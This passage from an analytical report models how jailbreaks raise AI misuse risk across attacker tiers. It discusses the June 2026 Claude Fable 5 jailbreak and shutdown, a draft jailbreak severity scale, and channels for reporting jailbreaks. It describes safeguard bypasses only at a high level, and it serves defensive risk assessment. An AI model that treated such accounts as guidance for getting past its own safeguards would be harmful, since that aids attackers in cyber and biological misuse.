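Later work covers more kinds of attacker but handles safeguards more crudely. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They ran each model many times with values drawn from experts' ranges to get a spread of possible harm instead of one number.

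Murray and colleagues leave out the access chance because they think determined attackers can currently jailbreak even leading models, though they say it will matter more as safeguards improve. Leaving it out is equivalent to setting *A* at 100% for everyone, which in the invented example would give 1.6 extra successes instead of 0.075, or 21 times as many. The shortcut is reasonable for a model that rarely refuses, but poor for novices trying to misuse a well-defended one.

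In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) sort cyberattackers into five tiers and estimate the extra harm per year that each tier could cause with a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To adjust for access, they multiply each tier's harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model.

| Release | Multiplier, lowest tier | Multiplier, highest tier | Extra harm per year |
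|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 1 | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 | 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
| Access for vetted customers | 0.001 | 0.09 | $0.32 billion |

The multipliers for vetted access make sense, since a state can set up a front company more easily than an amateur can. The ones for safety filters are harder to believe. Under them, filters remove 40% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 55% from the most skilled, although skilled attackers should be better at getting past filters. Filters may stop less of the harm from amateurs because amateurs ask for things that look harmless, such as an ordinary business email, but Anterola and colleagues give no evidence for the multipliers and call them their own assumptions.

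Their estimate also handles *N* differently from the tiered formula. It counts attacks that happen only because of AI and leaves out any improvement in attacks that would have happened anyway. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed, each causing $10,000 in losses. AI adds 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, which cause $19.2 billion in losses. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts to 12%, it would cause another $16 billion in losses, which the estimate would leave out.

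The tiered formula has the opposite gap, because its *N* includes only people who would have tried without the model. A full estimate needs both groups:

extra successes in a tier = *N* × *A* × *G* + *M* × *A* × *S*

*M* is the number of people who try only because the model is available, and *S* is their full chance of success with it, since they would have had no chance without it.

Righetti's model of bioterrorism by lone attackers allows for both effects. It compares the present with a future in which AI systems can coach people through laboratory work and planning an attack. For each tier, the number of capable attempts per year is the number of people in the tier multiplied by the share able to make a virus and the share who would try, using the model's central figures. This calculation does not include the chance that the authorities stop the attacker.

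| Tier | Able to make a virus, now | Able with AI coaching | Capable attempts per year, now | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 20% | 40% | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or technology | 1% | 11% | 0.006 | 0.132 |
| Everyone else with the means | 0.1% | 1% | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| Total | | | 0.017 | 0.190 |

With AI coaching, people with doctorates go from about half of the total to a tenth, while graduates go from about a third to more than two-thirds. Coaching has an effect here like that of the public jailbreak template in the invented example. Part of the change comes from *M*, because Righetti assumes that the share of people who would try doubles in the two lower tiers.

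Righetti's full estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.15% now and 1.0% with AI coaching. It includes the chance that the attacker gets caught and the chance that an outbreak spreads. Both figures assume no further safeguards. A developer with strong safeguards could argue for a lower figure, but would have to supply the chance of access for each tier.

### The least protected model that is good enough

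Each estimate so far has covered one AI model. But an attacker whom one model refuses can try another, as FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, and the cost of getting past safeguards varies more than a hundredfold between leading models. The attacker doesn't need the best model, so the relevant safeguards are those of the least protected model that can do the task.

Suppose attackers try a well-protected closed model first and turn to an open-weight model if that fails. Their average gain is then

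average gain = *A*₁ × *G*₁ + (1 − *A*₁) × *A*₂ × *G*₂

where 1 stands for the closed model and 2 for the open one. In the invented example, the closed model gives novices a gain of 0.1 percentage points. Suppose the open model gives them 0.06 points, and nine in ten can get it to work. The 1,000 novices then produce these extra successes per year:

| | No open-weight alternative | Open-weight alternative |
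|---|---|---|
| No public jailbreak for the closed model | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Public jailbreak for the closed model | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Ignoring alternatives understates the overall risk and overstates the importance of one company's safeguards. An estimate that leaves out the open model puts the novices' risk at 0.01 instead of 0.54, and it predicts that a public jailbreak for the closed model would add 0.49 successes instead of 0.23.

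If the open model can't do the task at all, its gain is zero and the first column applies. The analyst therefore has to check which models are good enough for each task. For some tasks, open models already are. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 study found that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants this kind of help has little reason to jailbreak a better model.

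For tasks that only the best closed models can do, safeguards delay misuse until an open model catches up. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, but the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private results are probably a better guide to unfamiliar tasks, including most harmful projects.

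The gap can also differ by field. In a joint British and American government test reported by The Decoder, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2. Its safeguards blocked none of the hacking work. An analyst should therefore set the access chance close to 100% for anyone who can reach the model, if the attack is within Kimi K3's abilities. The safeguards of the American models still matter for harder attacks.

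Substitution also weakens each company's incentive to improve its safeguards, because it can truthfully say that they make little difference while a rival's model is easy to jailbreak. If all companies reason this way, none improves. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's safety framework, in which the company states that its measures will protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. Analysts can partly avoid the problem by calculating the risk twice, once with the alternatives as they are and once as if every comparable model had equally good safeguards. The second figure shows how much a common standard could achieve.

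### Which inputs matter most

Each tier's estimate is a product, so doubling any factor doubles that estimate. The total rises more if the tier already makes up a larger share of it, and a public jailbreak changes those shares. This table changes one number at a time in the invented example.

| Change | Extra successes, no public jailbreak | Extra successes, public template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075 | 0.88 |
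| Ten times as many novices | 0.165 | 5.38 |
| Ten times as many trained individuals | 0.30 | 3.58 |
| Ten times as many experts | 0.435 | 1.60 |

Once a jailbreak is published, what an analyst most needs to know changes from how many experts would attempt misuse to how many novices would. An analyst who has spent months studying expert groups may therefore have the wrong data when a jailbreak template appears.

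The factors also differ in how uncertain they are. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one of Murray and colleagues' models, a ransomware attack on a small business. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Across the nine models, no single factor explained most of the increase in risk or most of the uncertainty, so better data on one factor would not be enough to make the totals precise.

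In Anterola and colleagues' estimate, the two lowest skill tiers produce about 73% of the extra harm. This share follows from the inputs they chose, so it is not a finding about unskilled attackers. They set the number of attacks, the success rates and the damage in each tier so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion a year, an outside estimate of all cybercrime losses, and they acknowledge that the dominance of the lower tiers is a modelling choice. The same paper estimates the chance that an AI-assisted attack takes over a company's network in two ways, getting 60% from test results for Mythos Preview and 8.4% from multiplying the chances of each step.

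### Where errors hide

The formula treats the tiers as independent, although novices usually get their jailbreaks from someone more skilled. If an expert finds a jailbreak and publishes it, the access chance rises in every tier at once. The average of 0.14 in the invented example therefore doesn't describe a typical month. For eleven months of the year the risk runs at an annual rate of 0.075, and for the other month it runs at 0.88. A developer who plans for the average will be overprepared most of the time and badly underprepared in the high-risk month. It is safer to estimate the two situations separately, along with how often the high-risk one occurs.

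That frequency also depends on the first tier to find a jailbreak. When more experts look for jailbreaks, it is more likely that one of them will publish, even if none wants to attack anyone. *N* doesn't include people with no wish to attack. In the example, a hobbyist who posts a template that works for a month adds 0.067 successes, more than all five malicious experts produce in a year without the template.

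Assuming fixed population sizes introduces another error, because a widely reported jailbreak may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. If the template drew in 500 more novices, each with no chance of success without the model, the total would rise from 0.88 to 1.13. People also move between tiers as they learn, or join a group whose more skilled members help them.

Most developers have only expert red-team results, so the most tempting shortcut is to use them for everyone. In the invented example, giving all three tiers the experts' 40% access chance raises the total from 0.075 to 0.64 and makes novices appear to be the main danger even without a public jailbreak. That mistake could lead a developer to restrict a model needlessly. Giving everyone the novices' 1% instead lowers the total to 0.016, which could lead the developer to release a model that experts can easily misuse.

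Multiplying averages also tends to understate the result within each tier, because the people who get a jailbreak are probably the more persistent ones. Splitting a tier into persistent and casual attackers would reduce this error but require twice as many estimates.

### How much of this is guesswork

Critics object that such estimates are guesses made to look precise, and much of the evidence supports this objection. Righetti's 90% range for the annual probability of an epidemic with AI coaching runs from 0.15% to 13%, a difference of about 85 times. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and arrived at similar central figures, but their ranges were also wide. Righetti also notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, reached very different conclusions from similar models. Because such attacks are so rare, past events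 give little basis for judging who was right.

The experts' judgements can also simply be poor. One of Murray and colleagues' nine experts gave an estimate for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used an AI model to play several experts. On the one scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

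In biology, limited data and the role of hands-on knowledge make it hard to set a credible baseline or track change from it, according to experts whose discussion the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for more precise threat models and warned governments against requiring assessments that lack rigour. A formula alone doesn't provide that precision or rigour, because an analyst can fill it with numbers nobody has measured.

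Someone who calls the risk "low" without giving numbers is still guessing how many people would try and how many would get past the safeguards, but readers can't see those guesses. If the numbers are written down, a critic can say that 1,000 novices is too many or that a 1% chance of access is too low, and anyone can work out how much the correction changes the estimate.

Comparisons are also more reliable than totals. In the invented example, the public template multiplies the risk by about 12. If all three population sizes were ten times too low, the total would be too, but the template would still multiply it by 12. An error in only one tier does change the ratio, which falls to about 4 with ten times as many experts and rises to about 33 with ten times as many novices. In every case, a working public jailbreak makes the risk several times larger. A developer could reasonably use this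 result to decide whether to spend more on finding and blocking public jailbreaks quickly, even without knowing whether the yearly total was closer to 0.01 or 1.

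## Rating a newly reported jailbreak

When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer has hours or days to decide how serious it is, which is rarely long enough to estimate the jailbreak's effect on annual risk. If the rating is too low, attackers may get weeks to use a dangerous technique. If it is too high, engineers drop more urgent work, or the public needlessly loses a useful model. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic reacted very differently to the same report, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks.

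### The Claude Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards by prompting it, and it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the US Treasury Secretary, according to Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, which draws on press reports.

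On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government put both models under export controls. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred every foreign national from using them, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Most public information about the government's reasons comes from the press. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, citing Axios, reports that officials were worried about a jailbreak that got around the classifiers for cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. They saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration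 hoped Anthropic would fix the safety issue and Fable would return to general release.

Anthropic described a much smaller problem. Weaker models, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities when the company tested them. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a precaution.

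It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so the change may do little to keep anyone from finding them, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request.

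The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 came back the next day, under what *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called a fragile truce.

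### Four axes

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale within days of the settlement, Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The company is working on the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and has four axes.

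| Axis | High score | Low or zero score | Skill involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts | Existing tools can do the same | Domain skill |
| Breadth | The technique works on many tasks and targets | It works on a single vulnerability | Neither directly |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | Prompting skill, to use the technique |
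| Discoverability | It is public, or very easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Prompting skill, to find the technique |

Anthropic scores ease of weaponization as if the attacker already had the technique, so the last two axes roughly measure how hard a jailbreak is to use and how hard it is to discover. Separating them is probably the scale's best feature.

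A jailbreak that needs an expert prompter and fifty retries, but gets the model to write attack code that would impress professional hackers, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. A template that anyone can paste, but that produces only a crude script, would get the opposite scores. An unskilled attacker who wants to extort a hospital could use the template immediately but would gain little from it. The first jailbreak would help him far more, but only if someone else operated it for him.

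Capability gain and ease of weaponization can overlap, because turning a known technique into a working attack can take hacking skill as well as prompting skill. If the model finds a flaw but leaves the attacker to write the exploit, one rater might lower the score for capability gain, another might lower the score for ease of weaponization, and a third might lower both, counting the same obstacle twice.

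In the formula for annual risk, capability gain corresponds to the gain *G*, while ease of weaponization and discoverability affect the access chance *A*. Breadth matters because an attack has several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with all of them. No axis measures how many people would attempt an attack, so the scale is a poor substitute for a threat model, though it can supply some of the inputs.

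### From scores to levels

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low, Medium, High and Critical (CJS-4). It intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

Adding may seem wrong, since a risk estimate multiplies its factors. But it works if every point stands for the same multiple of risk, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers:

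log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*

If each point tripled the risk, a jailbreak that scored two points higher on capability gain and two lower on ease of weaponization would be nine times as dangerous in one respect and a ninth as dangerous in the other. Its overall risk would stay the same, and so would its total score. However, Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic only "in spirit" and gives no evidence that a point on one axis is worth as much as a point on another.

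A logarithmic scale also handles zero poorly. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is harmless however easy it is to find and use, but it would still get points on the other axes. Anthropic therefore stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

Under this rule, a jailbreak that leads a model to Log4Shell, which would have been serious in December 2021, rates CJS-0 today. The same example exposes a gap in the breadth axis. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is in software that half the world uses. Anthropic makes up for this by treating the calculated level as a floor. Raters can raise the level, for example if:

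- a single output is severe enough to need a response of its own, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software;
- the developer has no way to block the technique soon;
- the technique becomes much worse in combination with another unfixed jailbreak.

The rating can't be lowered below the level set by the four scores. This floor makes sense for a scale that developers apply to their own products, since they have an interest in low ratings. But the developer also chooses the scores, so it can get a lower level by giving capability gain a 1 instead of a 2, or a 0, which ends the rating. An outside rater would protect against this better than the floor does.

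The level is supposed to determine how fast the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of such a jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. But none of the four axes measures whether anyone is using the jailbreak, so a rater would have to raise the level to account for it.

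### Scoring Amazon's technique

The table below uses the scale to rate the technique that took Fable 5 offline, assuming for illustration that every axis runs from 0 to 4. The scores are rough judgements based on public accounts.

| Axis | Score | Reason | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, or 1 at most | Weaker models produced the same results | Anthropic's own tests |
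| Breadth | 1 | The technique found several vulnerabilities, but all by the same kind of task | Anthropic's description, which conflicts with officials' reported fears |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 to 3 | Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or the skill they took | Little evidence either way |
| Discoverability | 0 to 3 | The technique was not public, but Amazon's researchers seem to have found it quickly | The dates of the launch and the order |

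If capability gain is 0, the finding is CJS-0, the informational level, even though the government shut down a leading model over it. If capability gain is 1, the total is between 3 and 8, which would be Low or Medium under invented cut-offs of four points per level (1 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 is Medium, and so on).

The result would be very different if officials' reported fears were correct. If the jailbreak had given expert-level help in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and a similar scale covered all three, capability gain and breadth would both score 4. The total would then be between 9 and 14, which is High or Critical. So the dispute depended on two facts, whether other models could do the same and how much else the technique unlocked.

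Anthropic's tests show that weaker models could reproduce the results in Amazon's report, but not that those results were the most the technique could get out of Fable 5. Researchers who want to prove that a safeguard has failed may well stop at a mild example, while someone with worse intentions would ask for more. To score capability gain and breadth properly, a tester would have to apply the technique to a wide range of dangerous tasks, including some that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, but its announcement doesn't describe a test of that kind.

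There is also little outside confirmation. Anthropic reports that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement does not say this.

Anthropic also sorts jailbreaks into three types. Minor ones unlock only requests that are probably harmless, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class of them. It put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June in the minor group. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) calls the same finding an alleged narrow jailbreak. An agreed scale would not have settled the matter, but officials would have known what to test first.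 Giving the same tasks to some older models might have taken a day, and the result would have been more convincing from CAISI than from the company whose product was offline.

### Lessons from rating software flaws

Anthropic modelled its scale partly on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, considers the four axes a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes people made with CVSS. Organisations used CVSS scores to decide what to fix first, although the scores didn't reflect whether attackers were exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on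 CVSS.

A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it can let an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. A similar system for jailbreaks would need data on which techniques attackers use. Security companies see some of this data in logs that criminals leave exposed, but AI developers hold most of it. Developers could make any severity scale more useful by publishing how often they see each class of jailbreak in real traffic.

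Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak can also be far more dangerous in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic's scale rates the technique, so a company that uses the model still has to work out what a jailbreak would mean for its own systems. Most companies never did this kind of assessment with CVSS scores, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't do it with jailbreaks either.

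Its other main objection is that companies whose models are being assessed will lack credibility if they maintain the scale themselves. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in who maintains the scale, but the developers do have a conflict of interest.

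*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug-bounty programme 0din, treats the number of models and vendors that a jailbreak affects as a core part of its severity, along with how flexibly an attacker can redirect it to new subjects. Anthropic's breadth axis resembles the measure of flexibility, but none of its four axes covers the number of models and vendors, which is a serious omission. A company can block a technique that works only on its own model, but if the technique works on ten companies' models, attackers lose very little when one company blocks it because they can move to another model.

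The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's axes, so the industry seems to be converging on the same basic questions. The Forum's members also include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic did not name among its drafting partners. Wider membership should make companies less likely to invent their own scales, but the objection about ownership remains because the Forum represents the developers.

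All these efforts assume that jailbreaks will keep appearing. Resilient Cyber cites a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI safeguards. It matters less for a threat model than it might seem to, because it establishes that a working jailbreak exists but not whether finding one would take ten minutes or ten years.

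### When a secret technique gets out

Discoverability can change faster than the other three scores. Anthropic gives a full score to a technique that is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It gives zero to a technique that takes months of specialist work "and/or" that a trusted reporter keeps confidential.

That "and/or" allows contradictory scores. If a trusted researcher stumbles on a simple jailbreak in an afternoon and tells only the developer, the technique deserves a full score because anyone could find it, but also a zero because the researcher has not spread it. Amazon's technique may have been such a case. Unless its researchers had access before the launch, they found the technique, wrote it up and got it to the government within three days. The full score seems safer, since the next person to stumble on the technique may not be trustworthy.

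Even a technique that is truly hard to find stays secret only until someone posts it. For example, a technique that scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for breadth, 4 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability has a total of 10, which is High under the invented cut-offs. If someone posts it, its discoverability score rises to 4 and its total to 14, which is Critical, although neither the technique nor the model has changed.

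With equally spaced cut-offs, a jump from 0 to 4 on a single axis always adds exactly one level, which is probably too little. Anthropic intends one level to mean "several times" more serious, but in the invented example used earlier for annual risk, a public template multiplied the total risk nearly twelvefold and the risk from novices fiftyfold.

A rating could allow for this by including the chance, *q*, that the technique becomes public before the developer blocks it:

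expected severity = (1 − *q*) × severity while secret + *q* × severity once public

If publication makes a jailbreak twelve times as serious, a 10% chance of a leak (*q* = 0.1) raises its expected severity to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.1 times what it would be if the jailbreak were sure to stay secret. A 30% chance raises it to 4.3 times. The developer can lower *q* by fixing the problem faster and treating the jailbreak's reporter well.

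It would be better to publish two levels for each jailbreak, one for today and one for the day after a leak, than to rate every jailbreak as if it were already public. A single rating of that kind would be simpler, but it would put too many findings near the top to help anyone decide what to fix first. If the post-leak level were much higher than the current one, the developer would know to treat the jailbreak as urgent even before it leaked. Anthropic's draft allows raters to raise a level when the rubric underestimates the real risk, so they could already take a likely leak into account, but it does not set a time or an event for scoring a jailbreak again.

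Secrecy causes more trouble when the finder doesn't tell the developer either. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with disguised text and fictional framing, among other methods. Resilient Cyber calls this jailbreak alleged. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 had been discovered, but one or more people could still have found one and kept it secret.

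When the finder of a jailbreak withholds it, nobody else can test the prompt, so the developer can't score capability gain, breadth or ease of weaponization. A low score for discoverability would also be misleading, because the finder has made no promise of secrecy and could publish the technique at any time. An independent tester could partly solve this by sending the finder new questions and having the finder return the model's answers without revealing the technique. Good answers to nearly all the questions would be strong evidence of a universal jailbreak. Until such a test is done, a threat model should treat the announcement as a reason to raise its estimate of *q*, without assuming that the technique works as claimed.

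### Where a finder can report a jailbreak

How long a technique stays secret depends partly on whether the person who finds it has a sensible place to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the options in August 2026 and found few sensible ones.

| Developer and subject | Route | Conditions or result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Open reporting programme | No non-disclosure agreement and no payment; the finder can publish once the timing is agreed |
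| Anthropic and OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Bug bounties | The finder must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and does not see the grading rules |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No way to describe the method, and no guarantee of action |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | One report of a universal jailbreak got only an automated reply |

Barton-Cooper sent the SpaceXAI report himself in October 2025, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. One unanswered email would discourage the sender from trying again, though it doesn't prove that a company ignores every report.

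Disclosure rules are uneven, even between Anthropic's two programmes. Someone who finds a hacking jailbreak can discuss it publicly and report it to other companies whose models it affects, but someone who finds a biological one needs Anthropic's consent to discuss it outside the programme, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak. A leaked answer in biology can stay dangerous for decades, which is a reason for more secrecy. But it doesn't justify keeping the existence of a repaired jailbreak secret indefinitely, or failing to tell other companies about a technique that also works on their models.

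Companies may also have legal reasons not to examine a jailbreak closely, since a written record that a developer knew it was dangerous could help someone sue for negligence. A developer that boasts that red-teamers failed to break its models also has little to gain from rating a finding as universal. Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests models for many developers, says that companies listen to its reports but dispute the severity of the findings and set their own timetable for repairs. Independent researchers have much less influence than FAR.AI.

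Some people who find a jailbreak publish it on social media, where attackers can copy it before the developer blocks it, and others may sell it. Anthropic has warned that a malicious researcher might turn to the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels, but its open programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking is unpaid.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules and let finders appeal to an independent expert. For the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would accept reports all year, rate them by one standard, alert every affected company at once and let the finder publish after a fixed period. Software security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center, though developers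 don't have to respond. The Frontier Model Forum's member companies have had an agreement to share information about threats since March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications* list, but it doesn't give outside finders a place to send reports.

A clearing house would solve much of the rating problem, because an independent expert would choose the scores and could test one technique on many companies' models. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that intelligence services would want to steal. The hardest decision would be how long to keep each jailbreak secret. Software companies traditionally got a few months to repair a flaw, while Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two and a half weeks of the June order. But a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models has to stay secret until the slowest company has blocked it, and the longer that takes, the more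 likely someone else is to find it.

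## Setting and revising risk thresholds

Severity ratings help a developer respond to a jailbreak that already exists. Before releasing a model, the developer needs two rules for deciding whether it requires strong safeguards and how strong they must be. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to require strong safeguards. A safeguard requirement is the minimum effort it must take an attacker to get past them. For example, a developer might decide that if a model can help biology graduates make a known pathogen, a graduate must need at least 500 hours to get past its safeguards (an invented figure). Companies have written capability thresholds in some detail but have said much less about safeguard requirements.

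### Whose abilities count

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table compares the three companies' main misuse thresholds, with OpenAI's wording as quoted in the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

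| Company and harm | Whose gain counts | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | "Novice" actors, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyber | Nobody in particular | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated |
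| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | "Low to medium resourced actors" | No generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Nobody in particular | No generative AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic define their less skilled attackers by domain skill, while Google DeepMind defines its attackers by resources. None of the three companies mentions prompting skill. The radicalised microbiologist in Zhang's profile, who has graduate training and less than $1,000, is too skilled to count as a novice under OpenAI's definition but poor enough to count as a low-resourced actor under Google DeepMind's.

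OpenAI's "novice" isn't a complete beginner either, whereas Clymer and colleagues use the word for someone with little or no relevant experience. In Righetti's tiers, OpenAI's novices are closest to the 20 million people with a technical degree, and the 200 million in the bottom tier have less training. Leaving out the bottom tier matters little, because a model that can guide people with no training can almost certainly guide people with some. Leaving out people with doctorates is more serious, because a model might help them long before it helps anyone else and could do so without crossing a threshold written for novices.

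*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also raises the problem that OpenAI doesn't say what share of novices the model has to help. It could be anywhere from 0.01% to all of them, which by Righetti's head count is between 2,000 and 20 million people.

The cyber thresholds describe what the model can do instead of who is using it. For instance, a model would cross OpenAI's if it could carry out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. This makes some sense now that an AI agent can complete simulated attacks for someone who knows nothing about hacking. But the developer still needs to know who the attackers are to decide how strong the safeguards should be. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi (2026) finds this odd, even if cyberattacks are less catastrophic than the harms the policy covers.

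A baseline stays fixed when the companies tie it to a named date or technology, which prevents risk creep. Google DeepMind partly gives up this protection later, when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it may then consider that another company's public model is equally capable and less well defended. Anthropic also allows itself to argue from what rivals are doing, but if that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, must approve the risk report.

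Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is the most specific. It concerns a team with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Fable 5.1 was still below this level. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise with specialists and generalists shows how difficult that judgement is.

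Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter does not specify a tier of attacker skill. The chapter counts lower barriers to entry for malicious actors as part of the risk, but developers define their own risk tiers. It also calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, but does not specify for how long. METR (2025) released a framework template that any company can copy, with separate parts for risk tiers, safeguards and monitoring after launch. A company that uses it still has to define "novice" itself.

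### How much effort the safeguards must demand

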